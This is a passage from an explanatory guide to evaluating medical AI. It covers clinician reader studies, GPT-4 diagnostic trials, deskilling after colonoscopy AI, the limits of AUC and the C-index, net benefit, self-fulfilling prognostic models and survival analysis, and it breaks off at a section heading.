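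Reader studies tend to have the opposite problem, with hundreds of cases but only a handful of readers. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study with 17 readers and 500 cases, cites advice to use at least four readers, and preferably more. When the same readers work with and without AI, differences in their general skill largely cancel out. But AI may help some readers much more than others, and four readers give little evidence of how much the benefit varies.

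Statistical methods for "multi-reader multi-case" studies account for both kinds of variation. Researchers who can't use these methods may be too confident in their results. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled reader studies of lung nodules on CT scans. None of the studies reported the paired data needed to account for this overlap, so the pooled confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

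### Trials on written cases

In a written case, clinicians read a patient's history, examination findings and test results, then give a diagnosis or a plan. Goh and colleagues used six cases that were drawn from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then graded it on a 19-point scale.

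The reference standard here is largely expert opinion. The right final diagnosis earned two points, and good next steps two more. The other 15 points were for the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence, so a physician could miss the diagnosis and still score well. This scoring makes sense in a study of reasoning but may favour language models, which readily produce full and orderly lists.

In the trial described above, physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, which, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for the physicians who used it. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own. This may explain part of the gap, but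 the trial did not test any explanation.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by changing how physicians and the AI worked together. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to complete up to six cases, the same six that Goh and colleagues had used. For 27 of them, the AI gave its opinion first. The other 43 answered on their own, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. The 70 physicians completed 254 cases in total.

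| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, before seeing the AI's | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The primary outcome, the difference between the two ways of working, was inconclusive. Physicians scored 3 points higher when the AI went first, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6. The comparison with unaided physicians was a secondary outcome, but chance is unlikely to explain either improvement.

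This trial had no group that worked without AI from start to finish. The 75% comes from physicians' first answers, and they may not have tried their hardest because they were about to get a second opinion. This probably matters little, since the unaided physicians in the earlier trial scored almost the same. The rise from 75% to 82% also includes any gain from simply looking again, which researchers could have estimated with a sham model that gave uninformative advice.

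The second opinion did more than tidy the lists. It raised the score on the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Whether patients would benefit overall depends on how serious the 12 mistakes were, which the score does not measure.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the better result, because the scores for unaided physicians and for AI alone were close to those in the earlier trial. This is plausible, but the two trials were a year apart and involved different physicians. In the later trial, 39% of physicians used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. Randomising physicians to either the ordinary chatbot or the customised one would show whether the design made the difference.

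The AI's second opinion was also less independent than intended. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. But in a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it had not. Agreement between a physician and an AI that has seen the physician's diagnoses is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

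The analysis accounted for differences between physicians but treated the six cases as fixed, so strictly speaking the results apply only to those cases. The researchers randomised sessions of up to five physicians rather than individual physicians, and the analysis did not account for differences between sessions. They describe the trial as exploratory, which seems fair.

Small changes in the set-up can matter as much as the AI. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu gave 96 physicians ten cases and the same AI advice, but varied what they were told about who was responsible for the diagnosis. Accuracy was 59% in the control group, which was told nothing about this, and 50% when physicians and AI developers shared responsibility equally, although chance could explain that drop. It was 72% under a "dynamic" arrangement,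 which Liu and Wu think made physicians check more carefully when they disagreed with the AI. The researchers adapted the cases from a licensing exam's question bank, so some may have been in the AI's training data.

Liu and Wu also measured calibration, meaning how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. Calibration is worth recording because a physician who is wrong but certain may send the patient home, when an unsure one would probably order another test.

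A written case leaves out much of a physician's work. Someone has already interviewed the patient, examined her, chosen the tests and decided which facts to write down. An AI that does well with such a summary may do worse with a real record, which can be long, incomplete or wrong.

### Measurement during live care

In live care, researchers can score the diagnoses clinicians record, the tests and drugs they order, and how long they take. Finding a reference standard is harder. In colonoscopy, a pathologist can confirm that a polyp was an adenoma, the kind that can turn into cancer, but nobody knows how many adenomas the doctor missed. Researchers cannot calculate sensitivity without that number, so they use the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

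When no test can show whether the clinician was right, researchers often ask experts to rate the care from the clinician's notes. These ratings can be badly misleading if the AI helped to write the notes. Experts may reward a fuller and better organised note even though the clinician examined and treated the patient no differently. They may also recognise the AI's style and so no longer be blind to which group the patient was in. A trial in Kenyan clinics that used expert ratings of notes faces this difficulty. It is safer to rate things an AI cannot improve by writing well, such as which drugs the clinician prescribed.

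Clinicians may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. They may take more care with every patient, which can shrink the difference between the groups, or use the AI more than they otherwise would. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians were supervised and paid. All 22 physicians in the AI group whose transcripts were available had used the chatbot.

Use in a real hospital can be much lower. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week evaluation of SHAKED, an AI assistant for emergency doctors. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The 1,138 patients were in two parallel units, only one of which had the AI, and the average stay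 was 4.9 hours in both. Evaluating only the quality of the advice would have made the system look very successful and missed the decline in use.

Even when live measurement shows that clinicians work differently, a claim about patients still needs patient outcomes or linked evidence.

### Measures beyond accuracy

Accuracy doesn't reveal how clinicians reached their answers, what it cost them, or whether they will keep using the AI. Researchers can record several other things:

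| Measure | How to obtain it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Time each case, or use the software's logs | Clinicians get faster with practice |
| Changed decisions | Record an answer before and after the AI's advice | A change can be for the worse |
| Following correct advice | Of the cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI right, count how many the clinician corrects | Clinicians may hold back on a first answer that they can revise |
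| Following wrong advice | Of the cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong, count how many the clinician spoils | An accurate AI provides few such cases |
| Continued use | Check the logs by hour of shift and by week | Opening the software is not the same as using its advice |
| Workload | Ask clinicians to rate their effort, and count alerts | An hour of test cases is not a night shift |
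| Skill without AI | Compare unaided performance before and after a period of use | Patients and staffing may change too |

Two clinicians can be equally accurate with AI for different reasons. Suppose that, in 100 cases, a clinician and an AI are both right in 60, only the AI is right in 25, only the clinician is right in 10, and both are wrong in five. Without the AI, the clinician gets 70 cases right. If she accepts its advice in 15 of the 25 cases where it would help and in five of the 10 where it would hurt, she gets 80 right. A more sceptical colleague who accepts it in 10 of the 25 and none of the 10 also gets 80 right. But if an update makes the AI worse, the first clinician's accuracy is likely to fall more. Accurate systems make few mistakes, so to measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice, researchers may have to add cases that they know the AI gets wrong.

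When clinicians estimate a number, researchers can measure how far they move towards the AI's estimate. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the length of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. They calculated the "weight of advice", which is the change in a clinician's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the AI's. If a clinician first estimates 200 days, the AI estimates 220 and the clinician settles on 213, the weight is 13 ÷ 20, or 0.65, which was also the study's average.

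Clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimates. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so they would have done better by copying it. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also count how often reliance is appropriate, meaning that a clinician relies on the AI when it is better and not when it is worse. Clinicians did this about two-thirds of the time. But one agreed with the AI on 29% of images and two agreed with it on all of them, so the average doesn't reliably predict what another clinician will do.

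AI can improve clinicians' decisions but slow them down. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about 119 seconds per case. At that rate, a clinic seeing 20 patients a day would need about 40 more minutes. Some clinics would accept the extra time, and others would stop using the AI.

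Doctors may stop using the software as their shifts go on. In the SHAKED logs, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for only about 10% eight hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, but the department may also have been busier later in shifts. Doctors were more likely to use the software for radiology consultations, so overall use may be low partly because they sensibly chose when it was worth the effort.

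Averages can also hide differences between users. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a one-month hospital pilot in which 18 of 28 physicians used the AI daily and five tried it and then stopped. A trial's results should include everyone offered the software, because the physicians who keep using it are probably the ones it helps most.

### Skill once the AI is gone

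Clinicians who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. This matters when the software fails or a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced AI for finding polyps as part of a randomised trial, in which the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

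Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study does not prove that the AI caused the drop. It had no comparison centres without AI, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme during the second period, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested that the extra workload could explain the result. The largest drop was at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, and that rate might have fallen anyway.

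A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, but after its removal their rate was not clearly different from the one they started with. Another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better.

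The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Doctors may have become less thorough about tiny growths while still finding those most likely to matter. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without AI, which may encourage them to relax more than losing AI altogether does. Loss of skill has not yet been established, but it is a reasonable worry that researchers should measure.

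If the decline in doctors' unassisted performance is real, it also affects how to read trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI. Before the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the two later rates would suggest that AI improved detection by about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier colonoscopy trials may come from this kind of decline in the control group. Researchers can guard against this by measuring performance before anyone has used the AI, and by randomising clinicians or whole hospitals so that the control group never works with it.

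## What AUC can and cannot say about survival

Before clinicians use a medical AI, its developers usually test it on stored patient records and report an AUC. If the software predicts death within a year, a high AUC means the patients who died mostly had higher scores than those who survived. Whether the software helps anyone live longer depends on what doctors do with the scores and on how well the treatment works.

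### What AUC is good for

Developers can calculate AUC without choosing a cut-off, so they can do it before any hospital has decided how many false alarms its staff can handle. Unlike positive predictive value, AUC does not depend on how common the condition is. The sepsis alert in the earlier example would have the same AUC whether 2% or 50% of the patients had sepsis, as long as the patients with sepsis were equally ill in both populations and the others were equally well.

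A team that already has the scores and outcomes of a few thousand past patients can also calculate an AUC in days, while a trial of patient outcomes can take years.

### What AUC leaves out

A hospital has to choose a cut-off for an alert, and only the flags at that cut-off affect its patients. AUC also includes cut-offs that no hospital would use, such as one that flags 60% of a ward. Two sepsis models can have the same AUC but perform differently at the hospital's cut-off, or differ in how much sooner they lead staff to detect sepsis.

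AUC also does not measure calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the event. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same even if every predicted risk is far too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Experts often recommend more extensive surgery when that chance is at least 10%. Dividing all of ADNEX's estimates by 100 would not change the AUC, but no woman would reach 10%, even one who almost certainly had cancer.

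Real miscalibration is usually milder. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX had a high AUC of 0.91, but 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Researchers can often correct this by adjusting the estimates to local data, which doesn't change how patients are ranked and so doesn't change the AUC. But they have to check calibration first, and studies report it less often than AUC.

Good calibration across a population does not make each patient's estimate reliable. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) points out that two models can be equally useful overall yet give the same person such different risk estimates that only one would lead to treatment.

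A single AUC also doesn't show when the software made its predictions. A sepsis alert is most useful before doctors suspect sepsis, but the records it reads may already contain signs of their suspicion, such as an order for a blood culture. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early sepsis model from Epic, which sells electronic record systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC was 0.63 in an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays.

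Another study of the early Epic model found an AUC of 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when it excluded those made after staff had begun to plan treatment. Random scores would achieve 0.5, so the model was apparently no help when doctors most needed it. Excluding predictions also changes the mix of patients, so Yang and colleagues warn against attributing such a drop entirely to clinicians' suspicion. In a similar test, an updated version's AUC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

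Finally, AUC does not depend on whether doctors can do anything for the patients whom the software flags. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, predicting deterioration is not enough, and someone should also be able to name the action that the prediction will improve, such as moving the patient to another ward. The patients most likely to die are also not always the ones whom treatment would help most. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends AUC and calibration for models that predict outcomes, but estimates of treatment effects for models meant to identify who will benefit.

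### Net benefit

Net benefit combines the cut-off and the costs of errors in one figure. It starts from the risk at which doctors would be undecided about treating. Suppose that this is 10%. Of ten patients with exactly this risk, one has the disease, and the good of treating that patient must balance the harm of treating the other nine. A false alarm is therefore one-ninth as bad as a missed case. At a threshold of t, the same reasoning gives t/(1 − t), so for n patients with TP true positives and FP false positives:

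net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a hospital tries two models on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease, at a threshold of 10%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 35 |
| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 70% |
| Specificity | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| AUC of the yes/no flags | 0.821 | 0.818 |
| Net benefit | 0.023 | 0.028 |

The net benefit is 0.040 − 0.150/9 = 0.023 for model A and 0.035 − 0.060/9 = 0.028 for model B. Per 1,000 patients, model B misses five more cases but raises 90 fewer false alarms, and at this threshold 90 false alarms are as bad as 10 missed cases. Model B is therefore more useful, even though it is less sensitive and its AUC is very slightly lower. The 0.005 difference in net benefit is equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms.

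Which model is better depends on the threshold. With these counts, model A is better for doctors who would accept more than 18 false alarms to catch one more case, which means a threshold below about 5%. Researchers therefore usually draw a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

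A decision curve also shows the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one, and a model has to beat both. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 cancers and 164 of the 460 benign tumours, which gives a net benefit of 0.443. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would give 0.428. So despite its excellent AUC, the model's advantage over operating on everyone is equivalent to only about 14 cancers per 1,000 women. The gain is small because about half of these women had cancer and a 10% threshold means that doctors would accept nine needless operations to avoid missing one cancer.

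Net benefit still does not measure patients' health, because it gives a true positive the same value whatever treatment achieves. In *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that to find how much better off patients are under one strategy than another, researchers have to multiply the difference in net benefit by what a person with the disease gains from treatment. If treatment doesn't help people with the disease, the model doesn't help them either, however high its net benefit. The 10% threshold would also be wrong in that case, since it assumes that treating a sick person does nine times as much good as treating a healthy person does harm.

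The gain from treatment can also differ between groups of patients. In an example from Wang and colleagues, treatment adds 60 quality-of-life points for sick people in one group and 45 in another. The model misses more cases in the group that gains more. Across both groups, the model has a higher net benefit than treating everyone (0.4693 against 0.4667), but patients would be very slightly better off if everyone were treated.

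### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures and recommended reporting AUC together with a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the condition. The version published in a medical journal, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendation. A calibration plot compares predicted risks with the share of patients who had the event. It can show that a model overestimates some risks and underestimates others, which an average would not show.

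A low AUC suggests that the model needs better information about patients, and poor calibration can lead doctors to treat too many people or too few. But Van Calster and colleagues hold that neither measure can justify using a model and that no value of AUC makes a model "useful". They rely on net benefit to decide whether to use a model.

They judged the measures by two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with the wrong probabilities can't, on average, score better than one with the right probabilities. It should also either leave out the consequences of errors or account for them correctly. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and only one, the F1 score, met neither. F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and leaves out the people the software correctly clears.

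Klontzas and colleagues, who write for radiologists, strongly recommend F1 over simple accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. They also think AUC can look misleadingly high when most people are healthy. The worry is reasonable, since an alert with a high AUC may still be wrong three times out of four. But positive predictive value measures this directly, and net benefit also accounts for how much false alarms matter.

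F1 does not account for how bad each kind of error is. In the example above, model B has the higher F1, 0.48 to 0.33. It would still have the higher F1 if a missed case were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, although model A would then be the better choice. The use of F1 is less disputed for software that detects lesions within an image, where nobody can count the healthy spots it correctly left unmarked. Van Calster and colleagues make no claim about that task.

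### Ranking deaths and preventing them

An AUC for death within a year counts a death in the first week the same as a death in the eleventh month. Survival studies therefore often use the concordance index, or C-index, which takes account of the order in which patients die. It measures how often, in pairs of patients, the one who died first had the higher predicted risk. A C-index of 1 means every pair was ranked correctly, and guessing would give 0.5.

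Suppose a model ranks five patients with incurable cancer from highest to lowest risk. The table lists how long each of them lives, in the model's order, under three assumptions about treatment.

| | Months survived | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment prolongs life | 2, 4, 7, 11, 15 | 1.0 |
| A new drug gives everyone three more months | 5, 7, 10, 14, 18 | 1.0 |
| Doctors treat only the patient at highest risk, who gains seven months | 9, 4, 7, 11, 15 | 0.8 |

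In the first row, the model ranks the deaths perfectly but does not save anyone. In the second, everyone lives longer because of the drug, and the C-index stays the same. The third row is the only one in which the model helps anyone, and its C-index falls there because the patient with the highest predicted risk now outlives two of the others. To find out whether a model prolongs life, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors use it with patients whose doctors do not, for example with a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which the two groups die.

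The C-index also doesn't depend on whether the predicted survival times are right. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a paper against overuse of the index, points out that a model could predict that everyone will live twice as long as they do and still have a high C-index. That error would matter to a patient deciding whether to start a gruelling treatment. *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) explains that if two patients' predicted survival curves cross, so that one is at higher risk early on and the other later, even their ranking can depend on how researchers turn the curves into a single score.

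Another difficulty is censoring, which happens when researchers lose track of a patient, or the study ends, before the patient dies. If the third patient in the first row moved away after five months, researchers would know that she outlived the first two patients, but not whether she outlived the last two, so two of the ten pairs would drop out. This does little harm if people leave for reasons unrelated to their health. But if sicker patients tend to leave, the C-index can be wrong. In simulations by Lillelund and colleagues, it could even seem to improve while the model got worse.

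A review of 92 papers on survival models judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit the papers' aims. It accepts the C-index for ranking, such as when doctors decide who should be first in line for a scarce treatment. A common defence of using the C-index more widely is that models that score better on it often do better on other measures too.

Evidence on how often the C-index misleads is mixed. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) re-ran three published models from outside medicine. One, which predicts hard drive failures, has a reported C-index of 0.958 but underestimated the probability of failure by about one to two percentage points. A direct test of whether other measures would reverse the C-index's ranking of models was inconclusive.

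### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Doctors can make a prediction come true by acting on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes models that harm patients when used, even though the models' AUC stays the same or rises.

Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

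Suppose that, of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 80 would survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 would survive six months if all had radiotherapy and 20 if none did. The model predicts survival for the first group and death for the second.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
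| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 | 80 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Total deaths | 80 | 100 |
| Survivors whom the model identified | 80 of 120 (67%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Deaths that the model identified | 60 of 80 (75%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Twenty more patients die, but the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.80 and the share of correct predictions rises from 70% to 80%. A hospital that monitored only these two figures would conclude that the model had improved.

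A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. But a common response to poor calibration is to update the model. The updated model would predict 20% and be well calibrated, and the hospital would still deny these patients a treatment that helps them.

Losing calibration is not a reliable sign of harm either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes. A model that helps patients in that setting must therefore lose some calibration.

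AUC can also fall because doctors use a model's predictions to prevent harm. Suppose that, without preventive treatment, 100 people at high risk would have 40 heart attacks and 100 people at low risk would have 10. Doctors then use a model to find and treat the high-risk group, which halves its heart attacks to 20. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and a hospital might withdraw the model even though its use prevented 20 heart attacks.

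What a change in AUC means depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients likely to do badly | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients likely to do badly | Harm | Benefit |

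These rules assume that the model sorts patients into two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet these conditions, since most already treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues propose the rules for reviewing models that doctors adopted without proper testing, not for testing new ones. In their simulations without extreme treatment effects, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

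The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do withhold treatment because of predictions. After a cardiac arrest, they may withdraw life support from a comatose patient they expect to do badly. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, point out that the withdrawal then causes the bad outcome. The death seems to confirm the prediction, whether or not the patient could have recovered. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors refuse it to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, they may never notice that better machines have improved those patients' chances.

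Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered, because doctors limited their treatment or another fatal problem intervened. Experts estimated these patients' chances of recovery if life support had continued. Models with similar AUCs among the remaining patients could give very different estimates for these 1,429, so AUC was a poor guide to which model to trust for the patients whose doctors most needed advice. The experts' estimates can't establish which model is right either, because they are also predictions that nobody can check.

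Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a cluster randomised trial. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show 100 deaths per 200 patients with the model and 80 without it. They criticise American and European regulators because the regulators' plans for monitoring AI after release seem to focus on predictive performance, which would miss this kind of harm.

### AUC as an early filter

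The best argument for AUC is that it lets developers reject weak models without the expense of a trial. A company with ten candidate models cannot run ten trials as large as the Taiwanese ECG trial. If a model's scores rank patients no better than chance, clinicians can't use them to direct care to the right people, and the company can drop the model after a few days' work. When developers test several models on the same records, a clearly higher AUC is also a good reason to prefer one of them.

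AUC is less helpful when the candidates are close, as models A and B were. A good filter should therefore include calibration and net benefit at the thresholds doctors would use. Developers can calculate both from the same records if the model gives risks and not just a ranking. They should also count only predictions that came early enough to act on, and repeat the test with records from the hospitals that plan to use the software. The early Epic model would have looked much weaker under those conditions than its developer's figures suggested.

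This defence of AUC does not extend to claims about survival. A model with a high AUC on past records could still cause the harm in the radiotherapy example, because that harm depends on who loses treatment and whether they needed it. A high AUC can justify the cost of a trial, but it can replace a trial only if linked evidence already shows that the patients the model finds will get treatment and benefit from it. Even then, hospitals need the sensitivity and specificity at their own cut-off to estimate how many patients will benefit.

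## Choosing a patient outcome

When linked evidence can't show whether patients benefit, researchers have to follow patients and record their outcomes. They can count all deaths or only deaths from the disease, combine several events into one outcome, measure something that usually comes before the harm, or ask patients how they are. Death is the hardest outcome to dispute, but in most trials deaths are rare or take years to occur, and outcomes that appear sooner need more evidence that they matter.

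### Death from any cause

Counting deaths from any cause requires no judgement about why someone died, and hospital and national records include nearly all deaths. The count also includes any deaths the AI causes, for example by prompting a needless operation. For very ill hospital patients, 90 days of follow-up may be enough, while a cancer screening trial may need ten years or more. The main drawback is that many people in a trial die of things the AI could not have affected, which makes a benefit harder to detect.

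The cardiologist Eric Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published before late April 2024 had death as its primary outcome. The Taiwanese ECG trial was the first to use it. Taj and colleagues searched up to May 2026 and found no other among the randomised trials in their review.

In that trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, the alert group had about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients within 90 days (3.6% against 4.3%), and the hazard ratio for death was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The software sent an alert only if a patient's ECG scored above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population. About 10% of these hospital patients scored that high. Among patients with these high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90).

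This benefit is more credible than most that appear only in a subgroup, though such findings generally warrant distrust. The researchers had planned the analysis in advance, and an alert can help only the patients it flags. If deaths had fallen just as much among patients who triggered no alert, something else would probably have been responsible. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care, which could plausibly explain how the alert prevented deaths, although the researchers say they don't fully know how it did.

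Caution is still warranted because the confidence interval almost reaches 1, the trial covered only two hospitals, and many of its authors may profit if other hospitals buy the software. Another trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, used AI to look for weakly pumping hearts in hospital patients and found no difference in deaths (4.3% with AI and 4.5% without, hazard ratio 1.00). But doctors in the two groups ordered heart ultrasounds equally often, so the AI seems not to have changed what they did. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether an alert that doctors act on can save lives.

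### Survival curves, censoring and the hazard ratio

Survival analysis uses the timing of deaths as well as their number. Suppose a trial follows ten patients in each group for 12 months. In the control group, four patients die, in months 2, 4, 6 and 9, one moves abroad in month 5, and five are alive at the end. In the AI group, two patients die, in months 4 and 8, and the other eight survive.

The patient who moved is censored. Counting her as alive at 12 months would be too optimistic, and leaving her out would waste the five months that researchers do know about. They therefore include her until month 5 and then remove her from the number at risk. For the control group, the calculation goes like this:

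| Month of death | Patients still in follow-up | Share who survive that month | Estimated survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 6 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 9 | 6 | 5/6 | 57% |

Each estimate is the one above it multiplied by the new share. A graph of these estimates over time is a Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which drops by a step at each death. The AI group's curve ends at 80%.

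The hazard is the death rate among people still alive. The control group had four deaths in a combined 86 months of follow-up, and the AI group had two in 108. The hazard ratio is therefore (2 ÷ 108) ÷ (4 ÷ 86), or about 0.40. This shortcut assumes that each group's death rate stays constant. Trials usually use a Cox model, which lets the rates change over time but assumes that their ratio stays constant. With only six deaths, the confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 2.2, so this trial would be compatible with either a huge benefit or serious harm.

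Researchers can compare the areas under the two survival curves, which give the average time alive during follow-up, here 10.8 months with AI and 9.2 without. These averages are easier to interpret than the hazard ratio of 0.40, which doesn't mean that patients live 60% longer or that 60% of them avoid death. Comparing the areas also helps when the curves cross. If an AI sends more people to surgery, for example, deaths may rise in the first month and fall later, and a single hazard ratio could be near 1 and show neither effect.

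### Death from the disease

Counting only the deaths that the AI was meant to prevent removes much of the noise. In the Taiwanese trial, 0.2% of high-risk patients in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56). The effect is remarkably large but rests on few deaths, roughly two in the alert group and 19 in the control group if each had about 800 high-risk patients.

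The groups differed by about 55 deaths in total, so those 17 or so deaths are also well under half of the difference. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that, in the control group, high-risk ECGs predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as from heart disease. The software seems to identify people who are seriously ill for any reason, so a trial that counted only cardiac deaths might have missed most of the benefit.

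Someone also has to decide why each person died, and a reviewer who knows which patients had the AI may be biased in doubtful cases. Deaths caused by treatment are easily assigned to the wrong cause. If a woman dies of a blood clot after surgery for a breast tumour that would never have harmed her, her death certificate may not mention breast cancer.

Researchers must also decide how to count people who die of something else. The Taiwanese researchers treated them as censored when they analysed causes of death. This is common, but it treats a person who died of cancer like one who moved abroad and could still die of heart disease. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients die of cancer in the first half of a year, and 10 of the remaining 50 die of heart disease in the second half. A survival curve that censors the cancer deaths puts the risk of cardiac death at 20%, although only 10% of the patients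 died of heart disease. Trials can avoid these difficulties by using death from any cause as the main result and causes of death to help explain it.

### Why survival after diagnosis can mislead

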